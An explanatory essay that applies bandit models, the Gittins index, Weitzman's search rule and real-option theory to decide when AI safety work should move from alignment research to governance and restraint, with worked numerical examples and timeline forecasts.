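# When should a risk-reduction field shift from technical research to governance?

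## What is being chosen, and by whom?

AI safety is the field that works to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Most people in it work on either alignment research or governance. Alignment researchers try to build AI systems that reliably do what people intend, including systems more capable than any human. Those in governance work for rules on developing such systems, up to and including a halt. A person or a dollar can support only one of these at a time, and in late 2026 people in the field openly disagree about how to divide people and money between them.

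The pressure comes partly from the state of the research and partly from the speed of AI progress. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of the AI developer Anthropic, writing as evhub, judged most current models to be fairly well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that progress had accelerated sharply since roughly the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. He wants developers to improve capabilities more slowly, and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if they spent it on alignment. He saw little sense in this idea in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much and nobody could have said how to use the extra time.

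Amodei is not alone in the industry. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of AI development. The request is modest because, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, the signatories want the option to slow down later without asking anyone to slow down now.

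Some safety researchers want their colleagues to take up policy themselves. One of them, ethanelasky (2026), complains in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* that when researchers discuss competition between the companies, they end up resigned and wishing for more regulation, as if none of them could influence the text of a bill. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) has the opposite worry in *Against SURA*. He says the field thought a global pause unlikely until about 2023, rightly put more into winning one after ChatGPT appeared, and has since gone too far, neglecting what to do if no pause comes. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander's fallback amounts in practice to joining the race. On the same day, Herd and cousin_it (2026) published an exchange on this choice, *How should we split focus between aligning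 AI vs. slowing it down?* They started on different sides and ended much closer together.

### Research, governance work and restraint

Technical research tries to make the dangerous technology itself safe. For AI, this is mainly alignment research, along with related work such as interpretability, which studies a model's internals to try to work out what it is computing.

Restraint means slowing, limiting or halting development of the technology, whether by one developer, a state or the parties to a treaty. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes restraint that one actor can exercise alone from restraint that requires several. A company ahead of its rivals can "burn" its lead by spending the time on safety, or it can drop out of the race. It can do either without anyone's permission,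 but its rivals keep developing the technology. Restraint also comes in degrees. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) contrasts a pause, which stops progress and later resumes it, with pacing, which sets the speed of progress. He adds that nobody has yet worked out what pacing would involve.

Governance work is policy design, advocacy, public communication and diplomacy aimed at setting rules for the technology. It can produce restraint, but some of its results, such as a law requiring companies to report accidents, don't restrain research. Restraint can also happen without a law, as when a company chooses to slow down.

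Governance work is divided between people who study policies and people who try to get them adopted, and an argument about that division is easy to mistake for one about alignment. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a mid-2026 essay by the head of a think tank, argues that an extra unit of effort does more good in advocacy than in research. The author mostly has policy research in mind, and the main statistic is that US AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. The author also says explicitly that the essay does not argue for stopping research. A reader could accept all of this and still think that every alignment researcher should stay in alignment research.

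Several kinds of work fall between technical research and governance, and a useful way to classify them is by how they would reduce risk. Work belongs with technical research if it would help even if no company or government ever accepted a limit, and with governance if it helps only by making a rule possible, regardless of the training of the people doing it.

Evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, count as both technical research and governance. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each leading company with access like an employee's. They would help to assess whether models are aligned, which is technical research, and check that the company keeps its safety commitments, which is governance. Verification methods let one party to an agreement confirm that another is keeping to it, for instance by monitoring large computing centres. Engineers have to invent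 these methods, but they count as governance work because they have little use without an agreement. Safety standards are based on research and enforced by law, and small details of the law can cause problems. According to ethanelasky, some draft conditions for government-licensed evaluators, such as a requirement to be a for-profit company, might exclude METR, one of the best-known evaluation groups.

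An engineer can therefore move into governance without becoming a lobbyist. Someone who leaves interpretability to work on verification keeps most of her skills, so she loses little by switching or by later switching back. A mathematician who becomes a congressional aide loses much more.

The choice between kinds of work also differs from the choice between grand plans. Alexander groups the plans into two. Plan A is a global pause, hopefully a long one, during which researchers may work on alignment. Under Plan C, which assumes no such pause, the companies that take alignment seriously stop together for as long as their lead lasts and use that time for alignment research. Both plans involve restraint and technical research, but they differ over who would hold back and how much time that would gain.

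### A field, an organisation, a person

"The field should shift" is shorthand for many separate decisions, because a field itself cannot act. For example, a foundation funds a different programme, an institute drops a project, or a graduate takes a job in Washington instead of one in San Francisco. Raymond Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, observes that AI safety has no single strategy and that people sort themselves largely by local incentives. He thinks these incentives pull too many people towards cooperating with the leading companies and away from putting public pressure on those companies.

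An organisation can decide, within limits, whether to shift from technical research to governance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for years a technical research group, now calls for an aggressive policy response (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025, *The Problem*). But organisations also have interests. Stephen Casper points out that the leading AI companies present catastrophic risk mostly as a problem of technical alignment, and that the solution they describe could also make them enormously rich. A large funder comes closest to deciding for everyone, because dozens of groups depend on its grants. According to Douglas, Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder in the field, has never directly funded advocacy for a pause.

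An individual choosing between jobs faces a narrower question, which is what difference her choice would make. In *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, Halberstadt (2026) accepts that the debate over whether today's alignment methods do more good than harm matters to an independent researcher choosing a topic. He denies that it gives anyone a reason to refuse an alignment post at a leading company, because someone equally able who cared less about catastrophe would fill it. This argument is fair for one applicant but weaker for a hundred, since the supply of equally able replacements is limited. It also leaves out any effects of a departure beyond opening a vacancy. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #81* how public attention to AI risk surged when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the danger of human extinction. Calls from company heads for a slowdown added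 to that attention.

Researchers can leave a company without leaving technical research. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026) urges researchers to go, and one place he has in mind is LawZero, his own non-profit, which tries to build AI that is safe by design. A researcher who moved there would change employers but still work on alignment.

The three deciders' choices can also conflict. Suppose governance work could use a hundred more people, and a thousand alignment researchers read the same persuasive essay about switching to it. Each of them is right that governance needs someone, but if they all switch, it will have far more people than it can use.

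### The tools

Tractability is how much progress we can expect from a given amount of extra work. Suppose a million dollars would raise a bill's chance of passing from 2% to 3%, or a research programme's chance of success from 40% to 40.1%. The bill will almost certainly fail, but it is ten times as tractable, and the better use of the money if the two successes would be worth the same. Carlsmith responds to people who dismiss restraint as unlikely by arguing that what counts is the value of marginal effort, not the overall probability of success.

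This mistake is easy to make in either direction. Michael Dickens, in a review of the field for the research group Rethink Priorities, thinks that technical research and policy will both probably fail to prevent extinction, but he is more hopeful about policy. He argues that alignment is nowhere near solved, whereas SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, passed the legislature and failed only because the governor vetoed it. These facts describe how far each approach is from success, which is evidence about tractability only if a short distance also takes little effort to cover, and the last vote a bill needs can be the hardest to win.

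Marginal return is the risk reduction that the next person or dollar adds, rather than the average. Suppose a thousand alignment researchers have together cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, or 0.01 points each, and a hundred more would cut it by another 0.2 points, or 0.002 each. Suppose also that a hundred governance workers have cut it by 0.5 points, or 0.005 each, and a hundred more would cut it by another 0.4 points, or 0.004 each. The average alignment researcher has then done twice as much good as the average governance worker, but the next recruit would do twice as much good in governance as in alignment. Nobody can observe these marginal figures, so people use neglect as a stand-in. According to the summary of Dickens's review, spending on getting safety policies adopted is less than a tenth of spending on research of all kinds. This suggests that the marginal return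 may be higher in policy work, but extra money can also do little in a neglected activity.

Bayes' rule tells a person how far to change a belief when evidence comes in. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

*odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if true ÷ chance of the evidence if false)*

Suppose we start with even odds, 1 to 1, that a problem is solvable. Suppose also that the success rate, λ, is 20%, meaning that if the problem is solvable and the field works on it at full strength, each year brings a 20% chance of a breakthrough. The chance of a year without a breakthrough is then 80% if the problem is solvable and 100% if it is not, so after one such year the odds fall to 0.8 to 1, a probability of about 44%. After a second, they fall to 0.64 to 1, or 39%. If enough years pass without a breakthrough,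 the probability reaches the cut-off belief, below which it is best to stop work on the problem.

The rule also shows why good news can be weak evidence. Suppose today's models would have a 90% chance of behaving well if researchers can align superhuman AI, and an 80% chance if they cannot. Seeing them behave well should then raise a 50% estimate that researchers can align superhuman AI to only 53%. Someone who reasons this way can consistently hold both of Hubinger's opinions, that current models are in decent shape and that future ones are a serious worry.

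Discounting means giving a later benefit less weight than an earlier one. At 3% a year, a benefit of 100 that arrives in ten years counts as about 74 today. In this field, the reason for discounting is usually that other things can go wrong during the wait, rather than impatience. For a delay to advanced AI, Carlsmith notes that about 0.75% of living people die each year, and he takes the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI to be about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would end both kinds of loss, another year of delay is worthwhile once it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The exact threshold depends largely on whether one counts only the people now alive or the whole future.

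The deadline hazard is the yearly chance that the dangerous technology arrives and ends the time to prepare. At a constant hazard of 20%, a project that needs five years has a 33% chance of finishing in time, and one that needs ten years has an 11% chance. This applies to slow governance work as much as to slow science. Dickens thinks it would be ideal to spend ten or twenty years building up AI policy as a discipline before campaigning for its recommendations, but he rejects this plan because the technology will probably arrive first.

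A choice is irreversible when no later decision can restore what it destroyed. A research team that delays a move into policy for a year can still make the move, but a team that disbands may need three years to reassemble, even if encouraging results come out a week later. Option value is the extra worth a choice has because it leaves room to act on later evidence. Waiting does not always have option value, because a political opening can close while the team waits.

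People disagree about which steps are irreversible. Katja Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that a halt to AI is very unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because people will hardly forget such a valuable technology. She therefore considers too much regulation a tiny error compared with too little. Leicht argues in effect that development may resume from a worse position, and Carlsmith worries that enforcing a halt could concentrate power. Grace seems right that development can restart, but the balance between companies and countries may not return with it.

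### Two ways to get the timing wrong

A field that shifts from technical research to governance too early gives up a solution it could have found, while waiting too long uses up time it could have spent securing restraint.

If alignment would take six years of full effort and dangerous AI is eight years away, a field that gives up on research in year four loses a solution it could have found in time. But if alignment can't be solved and governments will be open to a treaty only for the next three years, a field that sticks with research until year four misses its chance to get one. The decision is hard because these two situations can look much the same in year three, with many partial results, no solution, and able people who say they need more time. A trigger, meaning evidence named in advance that would change how the field divides its effort, helps only if it is more likely to appear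 in one situation than in the other.

Grace compares too much restraint on AI with too little, so her comparison doesn't establish that leaving technical research too late is a worse mistake than leaving too early. A field that leaves early isn't guaranteed restraint in return, and it may reach year eight with neither a treaty nor a method.

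## How long should a field work on a problem that may be unsolvable?

A field that has worked on a problem for years without solving it has learned something, though perhaps not much. Economists analyse what it should do next as a bandit problem, named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A gambler faces several machines and doesn't know how well each one pays. She can learn about a machine only by playing it, which means giving up whatever she could have won on another.

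The exponential bandit is the version closest to the choice between research and governance. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) analyses it mainly for groups whose members learn from each other's attempts and so are tempted to let others do the work, but the results also cover a single decision-maker.

### One safe option and one risky one

The decision-maker divides her time between two options, or "arms". The safe arm pays a known amount, s, every year. The risky arm is either good or bad, and she doesn't know which. A bad risky arm never pays. A good one pays lump sums at random times, λ times a year on average, for an average total of g a year. Since g is larger than s, she would always choose the risky arm if she knew it was good.

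For AI safety, alignment research is the risky arm and governance work is the safe arm. The risky arm is good if the alignment problem is solvable, and a lump sum represents a breakthrough. Treating governance work as safe is generous, but it keeps the mathematics simple to begin with. Rewards are measured in whatever unit the field cares about, such as risk reduction.

If the problem is solvable, the chance of working on it for t years at full strength without a breakthrough is e^(−λt). If it is unsolvable, the chance is 1. By Bayes' rule, then:

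*odds after t years without a breakthrough = starting odds × e^(−λt)*

With λ at 0.2, each year without a breakthrough cuts the odds by 18%, slightly less than 20% because the calculation runs continuously rather than once a year. A starting probability of 50% falls to 45% after one such year, 27% after five and 12% after ten. A single breakthrough would raise it to 100%, because a bad arm never produces one.

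A field's belief that its problem can be solved should fall according to how much work has failed to solve it, rather than how many years have passed. Keller and colleagues show that the total work done before belief falls to a given level is the same however fast the work goes, so a field working at half strength takes twice as long to reach that level. People who point out that alignment has been an open problem for decades should allow for this. If a field spent ten years at a tenth of its full strength, it did one year of full-strength work, and a 50% belief that the problem can be solved should have dropped only to 45%.

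### The cut-off belief

A short-sighted decision-maker would compare only this year's expected payoffs. The risky arm yields gp on average, where p is the probability she assigns to its being good, so she would leave once p fell below s/g. That is too early, because if she had a breakthrough she would receive a payoff now and also learn that the arm is good, so she could collect g instead of s from then on.

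We can find the right moment to stop by setting the cost of carrying on against the benefit. Carrying on costs her s − gp a year in lost income. It also gives her a chance of λp a year of a breakthrough, which would raise her income by g − s permanently. At a discount rate of r, that rise is worth (g − s)/r today. She should stop when the two sides are equal:

*s − gp\* = λp\*(g − s)/r*

Solving for p\*, the cut-off belief, and writing μ for r/λ gives the formula that Keller and colleagues derive:

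*p\* = μs / ((μ + 1)(g − s) + μs)*

The ratio μ compares her impatience with the speed of discovery. If she is very patient, μ and the cut-off are both close to zero. As she becomes more impatient, the cut-off rises towards the short-sighted value s/g but never exceeds it.

Suppose g is 1, s is 0.2, λ is 0.2 and r is 0.1, and her starting belief is 50%. Under the short-sighted rule, she leaves when her belief falls to 20%, after 6.9 years. The cut-off belief is only 7.7%, which she reaches after 12.4 years. At that point, another year of research costs her about 0.123 in lost income. It also gives her a 1.5% chance of permanently raising her income by 0.8, which is worth 8 today, so the expected gain is also about 0.123.

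Even the best rule leads to some mistakes. In this example, she wrongly drops the 8.3% of solvable problems that go 12.4 years without a breakthrough. She could avoid some of these mistakes by staying longer, but she would also spend longer on every problem that has no solution.

The result depends heavily on s, the value of the safe arm. If s were 0.5 instead of 0.2, she should leave at 25%, after only 5.5 years, and would wrongly drop a third of solvable problems. Two people who agree about everything to do with alignment can therefore disagree by seven years about when to leave it, because one of them values governance work more highly.

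### Adding a deadline

Now suppose she also faces a deadline. The dangerous technology arrives at a hazard rate of 20% a year, and its arrival ends the payments from both arms. This hazard adds to the discount rate, raising r from 0.1 to 0.3. The cut-off belief becomes 13%, and she reaches it after 9.5 years. If the technology still hasn't arrived by then, she will wrongly drop 15% of solvable problems.

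The technology probably will have arrived by then, though. If the problem is solvable, there is a 49% chance that she solves it in time, a 49% chance that the technology arrives first, and only a 2% chance that she gives up before either happens. With a deadline this close, stopping too early accounts for little of the risk of failure.

Among prominent forecasts that bear on the size of the hazard for AI, the shortest timelines come from the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecast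 of a superhuman researcher assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

Their main evidence was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had used the most aggressive version of their model to estimate the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. They also tried several simpler extrapolations. Most put the arrival of the superhuman researcher in the second half of 2027, and one put it in mid-2028. These methods don't provide much independent confirmation, because most start from the same recent acceleration, and METR's range for that acceleration was 1.3 to 3 times.

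In *Broad Timelines*, written earlier in 2026 before the METR estimate, Ord argues that nobody should be confident in a narrow range of dates, because well-informed people disagree so much and many of them are very unsure. His median is 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. His 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years.

We can convert both forecasts into rough hazard rates. A 35–65% chance over the fourteen months to the end of 2027 corresponds to about 0.38 to 0.92 a year, and a median of twelve years away corresponds to about 0.06 a year. The other numbers in the table are the same as in the example.

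| Deadline hazard (rate per year) | Cut-off belief | Years without a breakthrough before stopping | Chance of solving a solvable problem in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 12.4 | 92% |
| 0.06 (Ord's median) | 10% | 11.0 | 73% |
| 0.20 | 13% | 9.5 | 49% |
| 0.38 (Lifland and colleagues, low end) | 15% | 8.7 | 34% |
| 0.92 (Lifland and colleagues, high end) | 17% | 7.8 | 18% |

The hazard greatly changes the chance that research succeeds but has little effect on the stopping rule. Someone who starts at 50% should begin with research in every row, even the last, where she will probably fail. This follows from the assumption that the deadline cuts off research and governance equally, so when time is short, governance work also has less time to produce results. The argument for moving to governance because of short timelines therefore needs a further reason, such as a reason to think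 that governance work produces results sooner or can postpone the deadline.

The table also assumes a constant hazard, but Ord's forecast range implies a yearly rate of about 3.5% for the first three years, 6.5% for the next nine and under 2% after that. If he is right, a field that gets through the next decade or so can expect to have much more time, and projects that now look too slow would become worth starting. Ord gives founding a research field and training students as examples of work that does much good only if AI takes longer to arrive.

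Forecasts also change. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the median of one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, was something like 2070 in 2018, about 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by that November and 2027 by the end of 2022. It later moved back and then forward again. These dates aren't strictly comparable because the definitions changed, but a field that reorganised itself after each revision would get little done. The table suggests that this is unnecessary, because the time to stop changes by about three years across a fifteenfold range of hazards.

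### Slow problems

A lack of breakthroughs is much weaker evidence that a problem is unsolvable if breakthroughs are rare even on solvable problems. Suppose λ is 0.05, or one breakthrough every twenty years on average, and there is again no deadline. After 12.4 years without a breakthrough, a belief that the problem is solvable falls from 50% to 35%. On the faster problem, it would have fallen to 7.7%. If g is still 1, she stops when her belief reaches 14%. That takes 35.8 years, and even then she wrongly drops 17% of solvable problems.

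A slow problem deserves more patience only if its breakthroughs are valuable enough. If breakthroughs become four times rarer, each must be worth four times as much to keep g at 1. If their value stayed the same, g would fall to 0.25 and the cut-off belief would rise to 73%, so someone who started at 50% should never work on the problem. People who defend alignment research by saying that hard problems take decades have explained why the lack of a solution isn't discouraging, but they still have to show that a solution would be worth the wait.

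In practice nobody knows λ. Suppose she gives a 25% chance that the problem is solvable at the fast rate of 0.2, a 25% chance that it is solvable at the slow rate of 0.05, and a 50% chance that it is unsolvable. After the same 12.4 years, her belief that it is solvable has dropped only to 24%, but about 20.5 of those 24 points are belief in the slow version. If the deadline hazard is 20% a year, a slow problem has only a one in five chance of being solved before the technology arrives.

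A researcher can remain fairly confident that a solution exists while losing most of her hope of finding it in time. A survey question about whether alignment is solvable would miss this change, so it would be better to ask researchers whether they expect a solution by a given date.

### When the alternative is to look for something else

The safe arm in the exponential bandit is always available, but a researcher who drops a project usually has to look for another one, which may also fail. *When to Abandon a Research Project and Search for a New One* (McCardle, Tsetlin and Winkler, 2018) works out how long she should persist when this search is her only alternative.

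INSEAD Knowledge's *When to Abandon an Unresolved Project* explains that the best time to give up on a project hardly depends on its chance of success, as long as that chance is below about 50%. The person working on it mainly needs to know how quickly she finds new projects and how quickly she completes the ones that work. The faster she is at either, the sooner she should give up on a project that is making no progress.

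Suppose a researcher with the same λ of 0.2 and r of 0.1 needs a year on average to find a new project, and all her successes are worth the same. She should give each project about 4.1 years if every project has a 50% chance of being feasible, and about 3.1 years if every project has a 10% chance. With the safe arm of the earlier example, the same starting beliefs would give 12.4 and 1.4 years. The starting belief matters less when she has to search because poor prospects for this project mean equally poor prospects for the next, so she has little reason to move on sooner. Finding projects faster has a larger effect. If she needed only three months to find a new one, the 4.1 years would fall to about 2.1.

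For alignment, this model fits the choice between research agendas better than the choice between research and governance. A team that gives up on one way of interpreting an AI model's internals will usually try another, and most such ideas have less than an even chance of working. The team should therefore abandon an unsuccessful idea after a few years, even if the field as a whole should continue for a decade. A string of abandoned agendas is some evidence that the field should close, because they may all be failing for the same reason, but it is not enough on its own.

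Impatience has opposite effects in the two models. When r rises, Keller and colleagues' decision-maker leaves sooner, because the safe arm gives its reward at once. McCardle and colleagues find that their researcher should stay longer, because a new project takes time to find and finish. In the calculation above, raising r from 0.1 to 0.3 lengthens the 4.1 years to about 4.6. The effect of a nearer deadline on the choice between alignment and governance therefore depends on whether governance work is more like a safe arm or a new project. For an experienced policy analyst with a bill already before a legislature, it is close to a safe arm. For an alignment team that would first have to learn how legislation works and then find an opening, it is closer to a new project, and a short deadline is a reason to stay in alignment.

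McCardle and colleagues also find that a researcher should persist longer when hopeless projects tend to fail visibly, because the absence of such a failure is then mild evidence that the problem is solvable. Suppose that researchers have a 10% chance each year of proving a problem unsolvable if it is. With λ at 0.2, the odds that the problem is solvable then fall at half the usual speed, and 12.4 years with neither a breakthrough nor a proof lower a 50% belief that it is solvable to 22%. This is a reason to persist with alignment research only if such a proof is likely to turn up when the problem is unsolvable. An engineering problem can be hopeless for practical purposes without anyone being able to prove it.

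### When both options are uncertain

Governance work can also fail, and a field learns how promising it is partly by trying it. With two or more uncertain arms, the number of possible plans grows very quickly. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins found that one can avoid comparing them all by giving each arm a score, now called the Gittins index, and always working on the arm with the highest score.

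The index of an arm is the guaranteed yearly income that would leave the decision-maker indifferent between taking that income now and trying the arm first, with the right to fall back on the income whenever she likes. It depends only on that arm. For the exponential bandit, we can get it by turning the cut-off formula round and asking what value of s would make the current belief the cut-off:

*index = (μ + 1)gp / (μ + p)*

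At the start of the example, when p is 50%, alignment research has an index of 0.75. Of this, 0.5 is the expected reward this year and 0.25 is the value of what she may learn.

Now suppose the alternative to alignment is an effort to win restraint instead of the safe arm. She thinks there is a 30% chance that restraint is achievable and that, if it is, success would come at a rate of 0.5 a year. With g again equal to 1, the index of restraint is 0.72, slightly below that of alignment, so she starts with alignment. After about nine months without a breakthrough, the index of alignment has dropped below 0.72 and she moves to restraint. Success there would have come quickly if restraint were achievable, so a lack of it soon lowers that index too, and she returns to alignment. She ends up dividing her effort so that the two indices fall together.

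Here she moves back and forth as each option disappoints her, whereas in the earlier model the move to the safe arm is final, because nothing that happens on that arm can change her mind about the risky one. Changing direction uses up resources in real organisations, and the index doesn't include that loss.

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a related problem in which each option is a closed box. It costs something to open a box, the contents take time to arrive, and the searcher can keep only the best thing she finds. Each box has a reservation price, z, which is the size of prize already in hand that would make her indifferent to opening it:

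*z = −(cost of opening) + (discount factor) × (expected value of the better of z and the contents)*

She should open the box with the highest reservation price first and stop once she holds something worth more than the reservation price of every unopened box.

His example has two technologies that would do the same job. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. At an interest rate of 10%, developing alpha alone is worth 55.5 and developing omega alone is worth 19.7. Yet omega should be developed first, because its reservation price is 58.0 and alpha's is 55.8. Starting with omega avoids the cost of alpha if omega works, and alpha can still be developed if it fails.

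This is only weak support for alignment research, the long shot with the larger prize. In Weitzman's example, starting with omega is worth 56.3 and starting with alpha 55.9, so the order hardly matters. The example also assumes that alpha will still be available after the searcher tries omega, but a chance of restraint may not last that long.

The result also depends on the long shot having a larger prize. Weitzman shows that if each box holds either the same prize, R, or nothing, and there is no discounting, a box's reservation price is R minus the ratio of its cost to its chance of success. The searcher should then start with the box that has the best chance of success per dollar. Suppose that solving alignment and securing lasting restraint would be equally good. If alignment costs 10 and has a 20% chance, while restraint costs 1 and has a 5% chance, their reservation prices are R − 50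 and R − 20, so restraint comes first even though it is only a quarter as likely to succeed. Someone who thinks that aligned superintelligence would also cure diseases and end poverty will assign alignment a larger prize, and may put it first given the same probabilities.

Weitzman acknowledges that his rule doesn't allow for pursuing several options at once, abandoning one halfway, working to a fixed deadline, or learning about one option from the results of another. A field dividing its effort between alignment and governance faces all four. He offers the rule as a rough guide to ranking projects, and it seems reasonable to use it that way here.

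### How alignment differs from a bandit

Perhaps the most important difference is that a good risky arm keeps producing rewards, while a solution to alignment may produce only one. If so, the decision-maker returns to the safe arm after her breakthrough and her ongoing rewards are no higher than before, so she no longer has a reason to continue past the short-sighted cut-off. With the same numbers as before and no deadline, she should stop at 20% instead of 7.7%, after 6.9 years instead of 12.4, and she will wrongly abandon a quarter of solvable problems. If a solution also left governance work with nothing to do, she would lose the safe arm's rewards too, and the cut-off would rise to 33%.

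People disagree about whether alignment research would yield its benefit once or repeatedly. Someone who expects each generation of models to need new alignment methods should expect repeated benefits, so the original formula suits that view better. Someone who thinks that one method must work on the first superhuman system, which will then take over the research, should use the higher cut-off. This second view is more optimistic because it includes a final solution, but in this respect it gives researchers less reason to persist.

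The exponential bandit model includes only breakthroughs, but alignment research also produces partial results, which Bayes' rule can account for. A partial result that is twice as likely if the problem is solvable doubles the odds that it is solvable, which offsets about three and a half years without a breakthrough when λ is 0.2. Most results are weaker evidence than that. If good behaviour in today's models is 90% likely when the problem is solvable and 80% likely when it isn't, observing it offsets only about seven months. The chance of success can therefore fall even while encouraging papers keep appearing, if each paper is nearly as likely to appear when the problem is unsolvable.

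A breakthrough in alignment would also be harder to recognize than a payment from a slot machine. Researchers could have a method that works on every system they can test and still not know whether it will work on a more capable one. The field could therefore stop because it wrongly believes it has succeeded, which cannot happen in the bandit model.

The last difference is that governance work isn't a safe arm, because its value is uncertain, it can do harm, and it changes while nobody is working on it. A government that would sign a treaty this year may lose an election next year, or an accident may make possible a treaty that advocacy could not have won before. The Gittins index is the right guide only if an arm stays the same until someone returns to it. Mathematicians call a problem with arms that change on their own a restless bandit, and they have no comparably simple rule that always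 gives the best answer.

Some work on either side may also bring the catastrophe closer, such as alignment research that makes models more capable. Weitzman covers a version of this problem in which a miner has one machine and several mines. Each mine holds a known amount of gold, but working it may break the machine and end all mining. She should start with the mine that has the most gold per unit of risk. A mine with 10 units of gold and a 10% risk of breakdown comes before one with 30 units and a 50% risk. By the same reasoning, a field should do its less dangerous research first, even if the dangerous experiments would teach it more.

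<!-- For the editor: the estimates of Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino are left out. The researcher's note records that the tool refused pages of this paper as not to be used or looked for elsewhere, and asks you to decide whether the paper may be used. No decision was given, so nothing from it appears here. -->

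## Does uncertainty favour staying or shifting?

If a field leaves alignment research, its best teams may be gone when it returns, but governments may lose interest in a treaty while it stays. The simplest bandit problem leaves out this risk, because a gambler who returns to a machine finds it unchanged. Economists analyse choices that are hard to reverse as real options. The name comes from finance, where an option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share later at a fixed price.

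The theory recommends giving something up to keep a choice open, which is not the same as waiting when in doubt. A field choosing between research and governance therefore has to work out which of the two keeps a choice open.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Much of the theory comes from disputes about land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines when to develop a wilderness if its value is uncertain and development is permanent. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) uses the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

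Suppose a forest is worth 60 as building land. Left standing, it will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal probability, and the planner will learn which in a year. The forest is worth 50 on average, so a planner who compares averages builds now. If she waits, she can keep a forest worth 100 and build on a worthless one, which gives her 80 on average. The difference between 80 and 60 is the quasi-option value:

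*quasi-option value = average value of the best choice in each case − value of the choice that is best on average*

This is never negative, and it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made the same argument about business investment in a 1994 book, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out their basic model. A firm can build a factory that makes one widget a year forever, but it can never recover the cost. Suppose the factory costs 1,000, a widget sells for 100, and next year the price will move permanently to 150 or 50 with equal probability. At 10% interest, building now yields an average net gain of 100 in present value, while waiting a year and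 building only if the price rises yields 295. With the same odds of a 50% rise or fall, building now is profitable on average at any starting price above 91, but the firm should do so only if the price is above 156.

Good news has no part in this result. If the high price were 300 instead of 150, building now and waiting would each be worth 750 more, because the firm ends up with a factory either way, and waiting would still be ahead by 195. If the low price were 90 instead of 50, building now would be slightly better. Economists call this the bad-news principle. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1983, gives the rule roughly as follows:

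*commit now only if the cost of delay > chance that new information will show the commitment to be a mistake × size of the mistake*

### Research first or restraint first?

To apply this to AI, suppose that technical research would reduce catastrophic risk by 20 percentage points if alignment is tractable and by nothing if it isn't. Suppose also that alignment has a 40% chance of being tractable, and that restraint would reduce the risk by 10 points either way. A field that could choose only once should choose restraint, because research would reduce the risk by an average of only 8 points.

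Now suppose the field can change course once it learns whether alignment is tractable, which it can learn only by doing research. If alignment is tractable, the field continues its research and averts 20 points. If not, it shifts late and gets only a fraction, d, of what restraint would have achieved at the start. Starting with research is then worth 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10d, or 8 + 6d points. This exceeds the 10 points from an immediate and permanent shift whenever d is more than one third.

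Bernanke's rule gives the same answer. Shifting to restraint immediately turns out to be a mistake if alignment is tractable, which has a 40% chance. That mistake loses 10 points, so the expected gain from waiting is 4 points. The loss from waiting is 6(1 − d) points, which exceeds the gain when d is below one third.

The case for staying first weakens if the evidence will arrive whatever the field does, perhaps because AI companies continue their own alignment research. The field could then shift to restraint first and return to research if alignment proves tractable, still achieving a fraction, k, of what uninterrupted research would have achieved. Shifting first is worth 8k + 6 when k is above one half. When k is below one half, the option to return adds no value, because the field would do better to continue with restraint even if it learned that alignment was tractable.

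With evidence arriving either way, the best possible result is 14 points, which the field would get if it could change course without losing any value. Staying first loses 6(1 − d) points, where d is the share of restraint's value that a late shift keeps. Shifting first loses 8(1 − k), where k is the share of research's value that a late return keeps. The move that is easier to reverse should therefore generally come first. If d is 90% and k is 60%, the field should stay, because staying yields 13.4 points and shifting yields 10.8. If the percentages are swapped, it should shift, because shifting yields 13.2 and staying yields 11.6. If both are 70%, staying is better by 12.2 to 11.6, even though restraint would be better if the field could choose only once. A wrong start puts more of research's value at risk in this example, because research offers a 40% chance of 20 points and restraint's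 advantage is a 60% chance of 10.

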